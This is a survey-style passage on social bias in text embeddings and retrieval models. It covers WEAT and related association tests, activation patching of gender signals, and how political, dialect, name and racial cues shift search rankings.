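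Many embedders also start from a language model already trained to predict words in huge amounts of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) build on the mathematics of word2vec to link the arrangement of concepts in such models to counts of how often words appear together. In word embeddings, according to the second paper, longer vectors retain progressively finer patterns from those counts. Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral directions took on their characteristic arrangement early in a language model's training. An embedder built on such a model therefore has social and moral structure before its developer trains it on matching pairs.

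Hämmerl and colleagues tested how further training changes that structure. They first averaged the token vectors of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and looked for the moral direction. In English, scores along this direction had a correlation of −0.30 with the human ratings. After they trained the model on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other, the correlation was 0.86. The labels concerned logic, so the training probably made existing moral information more prominent in the vectors. It could also have taught the model some of that information, since the sentences describe people's behaviour. A few models had fairly high correlations without sentence training, including a Chinese one at 0.70.

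Sentence training can also spread associations from one language to another. Hämmerl and colleagues tested a version of XLM-R trained to give translated sentences nearly the same vectors that an English model gave the originals. Its moral scores in different languages agreed with each other more closely than any model's scores agreed with people's. The researchers concluded that this training had more or less removed cultural differences. Anyone who uses such a model to rank Arabic or Czech documents may be ranking them partly by associations from English.

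### Tracing the gender signal through a retriever

Chen and colleagues examined how gendered words change a document's score inside a retriever. They used Grep-BiasIR, which has 118 gender-neutral queries, each with a relevant and a non-relevant document. Each document has male, female and neutral versions, making 708 in total. One document says that nursing is a great career choice for women, men or "you", depending on the version.

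Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the neutral version tended to score highest and the female version lowest. A simple preference for men over everyone else would not explain why the neutral version tended to score above the male one.

To find where in the model the differences arise, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two versions of a document and saved its internal values. Then they reran the lower-scoring version, replaced one internal value with the corresponding value from the higher-scoring version, and measured how much the score changed. If it changed a lot, that part of the model carries information that contributes to the difference.

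Replacing the values at the gendered words changed the score even when the replacement was made before the first layer. The signal is therefore already in the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before it processes the context. These play much the same role as word2vec's vectors, so the old word-level associations probably persist in the input embeddings of newer models.

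Where the signal goes next depends on how the model condenses a document into one vector. Three of the five models use the vector of a special token at the start of the text. In one that the paper shows in detail, the signal moved from the gendered words to the special token in the later layers. The other two models average all the token vectors, and in the example shown, the signal stayed at the gendered words.

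Path patching narrows this down by testing the route from one component to another. In the six-layer models based on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the strongest effects passed through two attention heads in the last layer, and weaker ones passed through three heads in the layer before. In MiniLM, another small model, the effect was spread over more heads.

The researchers then replaced the output of each of these heads with its average over the whole dataset, which removes whatever the head contributes about a particular document. Score differences shrank, most of all between male and female versions. But some of the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions remained. In those cases, the neutral version scored higher because its neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?".

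The same heads also gave more attention to query words when they appeared in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads gather several kinds of information, including gender, and do not form a dedicated gender circuit. Switching them off to remove the gender signal could therefore make search worse.

Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal values while it runs. Their steering vector was the average difference between the internal values for two versions, such as male and female, multiplied by a strength between −5 and 5. They tested it on 100 documents at two places:

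- **At the input embeddings**, steering in either direction brought the male and female scores closer together. This looks like a cure, but the researchers could not tell whether the added vector neutralised gender or merely acted as noise.
- **At the late attention heads**, steering worked like a dial. A strength of 5 favoured the female versions and −5 favoured the male ones.

The dial shows that the heads can change which version ranks higher. Using it may also disrupt word matching, because the steering vector comes from heads that also match words. The researchers note that someone could use the same findings to increase bias.

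All five retrievers are small by current standards. They have six or twelve layers and descend from BERT or similar designs of 2018 to 2020, whereas many current embedders are built on language models with billions of parameters. The five are also closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent designs would be. The study covers one English dataset and leaves open whether age or race follows the same route and how much the layers' other components, the feed-forward networks, contribute. Repeating the analysis on a newer embedder requires its weights, so it can't be done on models offered only through a paid interface.

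## Measuring associations inside an embedding space

Some association tests need only a model's vectors, so even an adopter who uses a paid interface can run them. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Many later intrinsic measures extend or try to correct it.

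### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT is based on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words with two keys as fast as they can. Many people are faster when European American names share a key with pleasant words than when African American names do. Psychologists treat this difference in speed as a sign of an association, though they still dispute how well it reveals a person's attitudes. WEAT replaces the reaction times with cosine similarities.

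The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

A name with a positive score lies closer to the career words. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y.

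A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the result. The tester pools all the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger statistic than the real one. The effect size, d, expresses the difference between the two sets in standard deviations:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

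Caliskan and colleagues ran ten of these tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. All ten came out in the direction that studies of people had led them to expect. Five of them were:

| Target sets | Attribute sets | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.41 |
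| Male and female names | Career and family words | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts words | Male and female terms | 1.06 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.21 |

The flower test checked the method on a harmless association. Another test used names from a field experiment in which researchers sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview, and the vectors also placed those names closer to pleasant words. This result is suggestive, but the test did not involve using the vectors to rank CVs.

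Association scores can also reflect facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of each occupation name's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. A high score does not show whether a model has learned a stereotype, an employment statistic or both.

### Consistency and magnitude

Suppose X contains two words with association scores of 0.12 and 0.08, and Y contains two with scores of −0.10 and −0.06. The means are 0.10 and −0.08, which differ by 0.18. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.106, so the effect size is 0.18 / 0.106, or about 1.7.

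Dividing every score by ten reduces the difference between the means to 0.018, but it also shrinks the standard deviation to a tenth, so the effect size is still 1.7. The effect size therefore measures how consistently the two sets differ, not how far apart they are. With two words in each set, it cannot exceed 1.73, so 1.7 is close to the maximum.

The size of the gap matters for search because a gap of 0.18 could reorder many pairs of documents, whereas a gap of 0.018 affects only pairs that were already nearly tied.

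The p-value does not measure the size of the difference either, because dividing every score by ten leaves the order of the splits, and therefore the p-value, unchanged. It also depends heavily on the number of words. Four words can be divided between two sets of two in only six ways, so even a perfect separation has a one in six probability of arising by chance. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 possible splits, so a small but consistent difference can be highly significant.

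*ML-EAT* (2024) proposes reporting three levels of detail. The first is the usual effect size, the second is a separate effect size for each target set, and the third is the means and standard deviations of the four underlying groups of cosine similarities. These figures show whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words, or whether both are closer to career words and the male names slightly more so.

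### From words to sentences

Current embedders encode whole sentences, so researchers had to adapt WEAT. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts WEAT's words into plain templates such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is there." and applies the same formula to the sentence vectors. The paper also uses sentences to test stereotypes that are hard to express in single words, such as the idea that a woman who excels as an engineer must be unlikable.

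"On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders" applied the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) to seven encoders, all from 2018 or earlier. The newer encoders seemed less biased. On the test of European American and African American names, for example, averaged GloVe vectors had an effect size of 0.52 and BERT had 0.05.

May and colleagues warned against taking this at face value because some results made little sense. For example, one test compares maths and arts words, and another compares science and arts words. Both use equally large word sets and concern much the same stereotype, so their results should be similar. But for BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 on the maths test and 0.14 on the science test. For GPT, an early OpenAI language model, they were 0.89 and 0.0001. The researchers concluded that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence".

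They also suspected that cosine similarity was a poor measure of closeness for these encoders. The versions of BERT and GPT in the study had learned to predict words and had not been trained to place similar sentences together. Current embedders get that training through contrastive learning, so we can infer little about them from BERT's weak scores.

Templates are also unlike ordinary writing. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced in 2021, uses sentences from real text instead. A word has a different vector in each sentence, so CEAT draws many random samples of contexts, computes an effect size for each sample and combines the results. The tester can then see how much the association varies with context.

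*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, which tested 19 models from the MTEB leaderboard in 2024, is the main evidence here for more recent models. Its version of WEAT embeds sentences such as "This person's profession is nurse" and counts how many occupations lie closer to the expected gender's words. Like the effect size, the count doesn't show how large the differences are, because an occupation counts once whether it is slightly closer or much closer.

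The study also looked for directions for gender, age and wealth, and checked whether each direction could separate the words that defined it, such as "mother" and "father". Models that ranked higher on MTEB separated these words better, with a correlation of 0.76. This may partly explain why the higher-ranked models also had higher bias scores, since a model that barely represents wealth can't associate much with it.

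### What can distort the scores

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can find a bias where the training text has none. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2, and its dot product with both "man" and "woman" is 6. Under the proof's assumptions, equal dot products mean that the word is equally associated with both in the text. But if "man" is more frequent, its vector will tend to be longer. With lengths of 5 for "man" and 4 for "woman", the cosines are 0.60 and 0.75, so the neutral word appears more associated with "woman".

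Pairs such as "man" and "woman" have similar frequencies in most texts, so the error is usually small for gender. It could be larger for less closely matched sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

The researchers also showed that a tester can easily steer the result by choosing different attribute words. WEAT rated "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the largest possible effect size and a p-value of zero.

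This example somewhat exaggerates the problem because each target set contained only one word. Two words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. May and colleagues also count the real split, as they explain in their supplementary materials, so their method would give "door" a p-value of 0.5. Longer lists reduce the dependence on word choice but don't eliminate it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed an alternative, the relational inner product association (RIPA). RIPA projects a word's vector onto a direction built from word pairs, like the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but without first scaling the vector to length 1. In the example above, the two dot products are equal, so a direction based on that one pair gives a RIPA of zero. *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that the score can range from minus the length of the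 word's vector to plus its length, so unlike WEAT's effect size, it reflects magnitude.

RIPA also has limits. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023), it requires paired words and scores words one at a time, although some stereotypes are a problem only in aggregate. Its link to word counts also depends on the mathematics of word2vec and GloVe. Many current embedders return vectors of length 1, for which RIPA is the cosine between the vector and the chosen direction.

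Word lists cause further problems when testers adapt them to another language or culture. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) found that an earlier Spanish version of WEAT kept names such as Amy, which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a higher social class. Its nouns for science and art were also nearly all grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar. The researchers rewrote the lists, often using adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

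A list can also omit a whole group. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of a US expert who doesn't think to test for caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. Its method searches the vectors for groups of names and generates the tests automatically.

Finally, in some models nearly all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.8 or more. The association scores are then tiny, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies them. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed. It recommends the permutation test as a safeguard, but that test shuffles only the target words, so it cannot correct a bad choice of attribute words. A tester can guard against this by repeating the test with many randomly chosen attribute sets and checking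 how often they produce an equally large effect.

### Reading an attribute with a linear probe

WEAT compares averages. A linear probe shows whether someone could work out an attribute from a single vector. To build one for gender, the tester might embed 1,000 CVs from men and 1,000 from women, and train a classifier that computes

p = σ(a · v + b)

where v is a CV's vector and σ is the same function as in word2vec's formula. Training adjusts the weights a and the number b until p is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the other. The tester then tries the probe on new CVs. Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 90% would show that the vectors contain information from which the probe can infer gender.

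A probe that appears to detect gender may instead be detecting something correlated with it, such as nursing if more of the women's CVs come from nurses. A tester can reduce this risk by matching the men's and women's CVs by occupation. If a probe fails, the attribute may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

An application may not use an attribute even if a probe can predict it perfectly from the embeddings. For example, a document's vector might have just two entries, the first for its topic and the second for its author's gender. Document A is (0.8, 0.6) and document B is (0.8, −0.6). A probe that reads the second entry identifies the author's gender every time. But the query (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.8 with both documents, so gender doesn't affect their ranking for this query.

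A different query can change this, even with the same documents and probe. The query (0.96, 0.28) has a dot product of 0.94 with A and 0.60 with B, so A ranks first because of its author's gender. A probe on document vectors therefore shows which attributes could affect a ranking. To find out whether an attribute does affect it, the tester has to alter that attribute and check whether the scores change, as Chen and colleagues did by swapping values inside retrievers.

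### Do vector scores predict what applications do?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether reducing a WEAT score makes applications fairer, as many researchers once assumed. They used word2vec and fastText, a similar program that also uses parts of words. By rebalancing the training text or moving the finished vectors, they created many versions of each embedding, some with weaker gender associations than the original and some with stronger ones. For each version, they computed WEAT scores, trained an application on the vectors and measured how much worse it performed for one group than for another.

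One application was coreference resolution, which means working out who a word such as "she" refers to. A biased system might do this correctly for a male farmer but not for a female one. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with this kind of error for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText.

The other application was detecting hate speech on Twitter. In English, WEAT scores had no overall relationship with gaps in the system's performance. The correlation for recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system caught, was positive when the researchers had moved the finished vectors and negative when they had rebalanced the text. In Spanish, WEAT did not predict gender gaps, and the only positive result for bias against migrants was probably noise.

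The choice of program could reverse a gap. Before any changes to the English embeddings, systems using fastText were 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while systems using word2vec were 4 points less precise on hate speech aimed at men.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, extended the question to 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each model, they measured how much CEAT scores varied between groups, and how much the model's behaviour varied between the same kinds of group when it classified toxic text or continued a sentence. If CEAT, the intrinsic measure, predicted behaviour well, models with more variation in CEAT scores would also have more variation in behaviour.

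Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The researchers suspected this was because CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the behavioural measures concerned toxicity, so they recomputed CEAT with toxic and non-toxic words. The table shows the correlations before and after this change.

| Behavioural measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (Jigsaw data) | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
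| Hate speech detection (HateXplain data) | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text (BOLD prompts) | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose and the ninth stayed the same, but many were still not statistically significant. The 0.91 correlation is based on at most 12 models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text. Even after the change, CEAT scores had almost no relationship to gender or race gaps in the Jigsaw test.

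*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), a reanalysis of Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiments, also supports matching the measures. It took WEAT's words from the datasets used to test the applications. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even where the correlation was strong, an application using an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a fairness gap of about 0.1 in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1.

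An intrinsic measure can also agree with a model's behaviour because both were measured on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation that an earlier study had found this way. When the intrinsic measure came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. This is a serious weakness because an adopter usually wants to predict behaviour on data that nobody has tested yet.

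The type of intrinsic measure also matters. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to infer people's occupations from their biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in the fine-tuned models. The correlation was weaker for CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences. Five models are too few to settle which measure is better.

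Training after the embedding stage probably explains some of the disagreement. In Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiments, a neural network learned from task data how to use the vectors, so it could ignore an association or strengthen it. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the language models themselves for the classification tasks. A review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) fits this explanation. It describes weak links in some studies of fine-tuned models and stronger links where developers only changed the prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures for the language model and the prompted tasks, and found that the model's biases can carry over into those tasks.

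The link is still unreliable in newer language models, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found. The paper also notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements". Behavioural measures can disagree with one another too. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten output-based audits of ten leading models and found that they ranked the models' bias differently. Settings also affect the scores. When Cao and colleagues raised the randomness of GPT-2's output, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. Some of the weak correlations may therefore be due to noise in the behavioural measures.

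Dense retrieval differs from most of these applications because it can rank items by the similarity of their vectors, with no further training. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. They studied two versions of OpenAI's CLIP and one of Salesforce's BLIP-2, models that place images and text in a shared space.

In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 portraits from each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, and measured whether each portrait lay closer to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. Some portraits were blends of several photographs. For each portrait, the researchers then retrieved the 500 nearest sentences from about 20,000, each built around one word, and averaged the positivity ratings that people had given those words. Within each group, portraits with more negative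 associations tended to retrieve sentences built around more negative words, with an average correlation of 0.81.

The average correlation over all 114 analyses was 0.83. However, 42 of these were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The correlation also varied by group. When BLIP-2 retrieved images for phrases about Asian men, it was only 0.51. Larger models had higher correlations, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the two versions of CLIP.

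The two measures were bound to agree somewhat, because both use cosines between the same portraits and words from the same list. The result still matters, since a dense retriever also ranks by these cosines. But the experiment included no relevant results, so it did not test how much the associations affect rankings when there are some. It also examined the top 500 results, far more than most users see. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the text embedders that lead today's rankings.

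## How the geometry changes search rankings

The experiments with CLIP and BLIP-2 showed that associations affect retrieval when there are no relevant results. In a working search engine, many documents are relevant, and an association matters only if it changes their order. Even a very small contribution to the scores can do this.

### How a small component decides the order

Imagine vectors with just two entries, as in the earlier example of probing for gender. The first records how strongly a text concerns the topic of a search, and the second records its political lean, positive for right-leaning texts and negative for left-leaning ones. A query has the vector (0.98, 0.20), so it is nearly all topic with a slight lean to the right. Document A is (0.90, 0.44) and document B is (0.92, −0.39). All three vectors have a length of about 1, so the dot product gives the cosine similarity:

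A: 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.44 = 0.882 + 0.088 ≈ 0.97

B: 0.98 × 0.92 + 0.20 × (−0.39) = 0.902 − 0.078 ≈ 0.82

A ranks first, although B is closer to the topic, because A scores 0.17 higher on lean and only 0.02 lower on topic. With a neutral query, (1, 0), B would rank first by 0.92 to 0.90. The query's lean only has to exceed about 0.024 for A to overtake B.

A strongly right-leaning text on another subject, with the vector (0.10, 0.99), would score only 0.30, so a shared lean is not enough to rank a document highly. Lean decides the order among documents that are nearly tied on topic, and these are concentrated at the top of a ranking. Real embedders do not keep topic and politics in separate entries, but any component that the query shares with some documents and not others raises those documents' scores in the same way.

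With a top-k cut-off, a difference in score can then decide whether a document is returned at all. Suppose neighbouring documents near the cut-off have scores 0.002 apart. A document in eighth place that loses 0.01 drops to about thirteenth, and out of the top ten. The size of the drop depends on how closely the scores are spaced. If the collection were ten times larger and the gaps ten times smaller, the same loss of 0.01 would lower the document by about fifty places.

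### Politics in the query

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, by Tang, Deas and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether rankings follow the politics of the person searching. The researchers searched about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, an organisation that groups articles about the same story and rates their political lean. They kept equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, so an imbalance in the collection could not explain the results.

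GPT-5-mini wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about 1,000 stories, each pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning question. Both questions in a pair took the same angle on the story, such as economics or fairness. Otherwise the left-leaning questions might have focused on inequality and the right-leaning ones on jobs, and the retriever would have been responding to the difference in subject rather than their political slant.

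The lean of a result list is

(number of right-leaning articles − number of left-leaning articles) / k

with k set to 10. The researchers subtracted the lean for the left-leaning question from the lean for the right-leaning one. The result can run from −2 to 2, and zero means that the question's politics made no difference. They counted only pairs in which both questions retrieved another article on the same story.

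All five dense retrievers shifted their results towards the asker's side, by 0.023 to 0.045. A gap of 0.045 is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one of every four or five pairs of questions, and a gap of 0.023 is equivalent to doing so in about one of every nine. A single reader would be unlikely to notice, but in a large news search engine the shift would change many result lists. The study did not test whether such changes affect readers' beliefs.

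The researchers also used real questions from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. Two language models classified each writer's politics from the body of the post, and the researchers kept the 2,552 questions whose writers both models classified as liberal or both classified as conservative. Among the articles that two language models judged relevant, the dense retrievers' gaps ranged from 0.069 to 0.186.

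These gaps are on a different scale from the paired gaps, so their much larger values are not directly comparable. Only 40% of the Reddit result lists contained any relevant article, and half of those had only one or two, so a single article could change the score a lot. Over the full top ten, the dense retrievers' gaps were 0.020 to 0.056, close to the paired results.

### Dialect in health questions

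Tang and colleagues also tested whether dialect affects the ranking of medical answers. They used a collection of 112,165 doctors' replies from an online health service and 4,999 patient questions in White Mainstream English (WME), their term for what others call standard American English. Software then produced three versions of each question with features of African American Language (AAL), such as "y'all".

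Each search's score was 1 divided by the rank of the doctor's original reply, so first place gave a score of 1 and second place 0.5. The WME versions scored higher with every retriever, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. A gap of 0.05 would result if one reply in ten slipped from first place to second.

The researchers acknowledge that rewriting errors likely inflate this gap. The software turned "my gum" into "for me gum" and sometimes replaced "I" with "she". So they also compared 647 real questions that a classifier had linked to AAL with 659 real WME questions. Those gaps ranged from 0.034 to 0.091, although BGE's was not statistically significant.

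| Retriever | Politics, paired | Politics, Reddit | Health, paired | Health, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| BM25 (no vectors) | 0.043 | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

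The real questions came from different patients with different complaints, so the gaps between groups reflect both dialect and subject matter. For example, words such as "periods" and "baby" were more typical of the AAL group.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini translate the 647 real AAL questions into WME, then ran the searches again. The correct replies moved up the rankings for BGE, Nemotron and BM25 but barely moved for Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI. The paper presents translation mainly as a remedy that falls short. The results also suggest that dialect itself has little effect on the last three models for real questions, and that most of their gap comes from what people asked. But the translations may have dropped medical details, which would hide some of the benefit. The case for a dialect penalty on real questions is therefore stronger for BGE, Nemotron and BM25.

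### Vocabulary or something more

BM25, in the last row of the table, is a standard keyword-search formula. It scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It had the second-largest gap in the paired political test, so word choice alone can produce a political lean.

The researchers tested whether the dense retrievers respond to more than vocabulary. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in one group's questions, added up the scores in each question, and used a regression to estimate the gap that would remain if the two groups' vocabulary were balanced. On the paired questions, most of the gap remained, at 0.018 to 0.038 for politics and 0.021 to 0.047 for health. The clearest drop was in OpenAI's political gap, from 0.045 to 0.029.

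The Reddit results were more mixed. In the full result lists, balancing the vocabulary left BGE and Qwen3 with gaps too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps for Nemotron, Octen and OpenAI shrank to between half and three-quarters of their original size.

BM25 responds only to words, yet its gap in the paired political test also survived this control, falling only from 0.043 to 0.038. The control must therefore have missed some effects of vocabulary. One reason may be that it adds the word scores together, so a question with strong words from both sides gets the same total as a question with none. A gap that survives the control does not prove that a dense retriever responds to politics beyond the words.

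The researchers also trained linear probes on the query vectors of the four open-weight models. The probes identified a question's politics with an F1 of about 85% and its dialect with an F1 of about 99%, though errors by the rewriting software may have made the dialect task easier. At most layers, the vectors held more of this information than the model's input embeddings did, except for politics in BGE. The paper calls this a "prerequisite for, not proof of" an effect beyond vocabulary.

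### Names on CVs

An attribute can also affect a ranking when only the documents contain it, as when a recruiter searches CVs. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three embedders based on Mistral 7B, an open language model, to match 554 CVs to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put names associated with Black or White men or women at the top of each CV, then checked which names appeared most in the top 10% for each job.

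The researchers tested three models on nine occupations, which gave 27 tests. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of them and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had the advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. When the researchers compared White men's names with Black men's names, White men's names had the advantage in all 27 tests.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not mean that a White applicant was 85% more likely to be shortlisted. The design was also unusually sensitive to names, because each CV entered the pool many times under different names, and for a borderline CV the name alone determined which copies were shortlisted. The models also separated suitable and unsuitable CVs only slightly. On average, a CV from the right occupation had a cosine similarity only 0.0437 higher than one from the wrong occupation.

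The result also depended on how common the names were. For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. White names may therefore have had an advantage in the main tests partly because they were more common. That could still harm Black applicants, whose names would in practice appear less often in text, but it differs from a direct preference for White people.

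Wilson and Caliskan (2025) noted in a policy article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, that few laws require audits of such systems.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, compared name changes with changes that should not matter. They tested two embedders from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. When they changed the name on a top-five CV to suggest a different race or gender, the CV fell out of the top five about 46% of the time. Using a different name from the same group had a very similar effect. With Mistral's embedder, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top-five CVs.

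Much of the sensitivity to names is therefore general brittleness, but with Mistral's embedder the direction of the change also mattered. Changing a male name to a female one removed a CV from the top five 63% of the time, compared with 28% for the reverse change. Random noise would remove CVs about equally often in both directions.

The favoured group also differed between models. White men were the largest group in Mistral's top 10% for 73% of job adverts, while White women were the largest group in Cohere's top 10% for 48%. Anyone adopting a model therefore can't assume that it favours the same group as another model that researchers have tested.

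Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, made a similar comparison with ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps a vector for every token and adds up the best matches. Changing a name moved the score by 11% on average, substituting an invented string moved it by 14%, and changing a number moved it by only 1.5%. Each comparison used just five pairs of substitutions, in a non-standard version of the system. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, found that names of places and organisations, as well as people's names, distort text similarity.

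Training data can widen a gender gap in rankings. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes an embedder trained to match CVs with jobs. Its developers had removed applicants' gender from the CVs, and when they put it back into the training data, the gap grew by about 10%. It grew by about 6% when the mismatched pairs used in training were harder to spot, probably because gender was less useful for telling those CVs apart.

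Findings about embedders do not carry over to chat models that screen candidates directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of thirteen models to favour men and the only one to favour White names. Most of the others favoured women. A hiring tool that uses an embedder to make a shortlist and a chat model to assess it could therefore have opposite biases at the two stages, and the chat model cannot add back candidates the embedder left out.

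### Racial descriptors in police reports

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) tested how explicit descriptions of race affect search rankings. A language model wrote 50 short incident reports, such as one about a person attacking someone with a baseball bat. Each report had five versions. Four described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth did not mention race. Dutta ranked the versions for 20 queries that did not mention race, such as "Who assaulted someone?"

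Adding "White" did not significantly change the scores. "Asian" and "Hispanic" lowered them in all three kinds of report, and "Black" lowered them in reports of violent and property crime. The comparison with "White" is useful because it shows that inserting an extra word was not enough to cause the drop. By the usual statistical convention the effects were negligible, but some models still moved reports several places:

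| Model | Average score gap between race versions | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |

Ada-002 had the smallest score gap but the largest change in rank, probably because its scores fall in a narrow range, where even a tiny gap can span many places in the ranking. An adopter who chose a model for its small score gap would therefore pick the one that reorders results the most.

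The experiment exaggerates how far a report would move in a real database, because all five versions of each report competed in the same ranking. If a model placed the five versions next to one another in random order, the version without race would still be an average of two places from any other. The 1.82 for text-embedding-3-small is therefore about what chance would produce, while the figures above six are harder to attribute to chance. The average also counts a rise and a fall alike.

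Dutta warns that investigators who read only the top results might see too many White suspects and miss others. A lower rank could spare a suspect from unwarranted attention, but it could also leave a victim's case unsolved.

This problem also occurs in financial text. In *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models*, Sudevan, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that they link some currencies disproportionately to stories of risk or poverty. Swapping one currency for another could reverse a prediction of whether a borrower would default. These tests involved predictions, so they do not show how much a currency's name affects search rankings.

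### Answers the model already expects

A retriever can also rank a document higher because it contains the answer that the model associates with the query. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers, from early ones such as DPR to Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For a query about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, they compared two passages that were identical except that one named India, the correct answer, and the other named Bulgaria.

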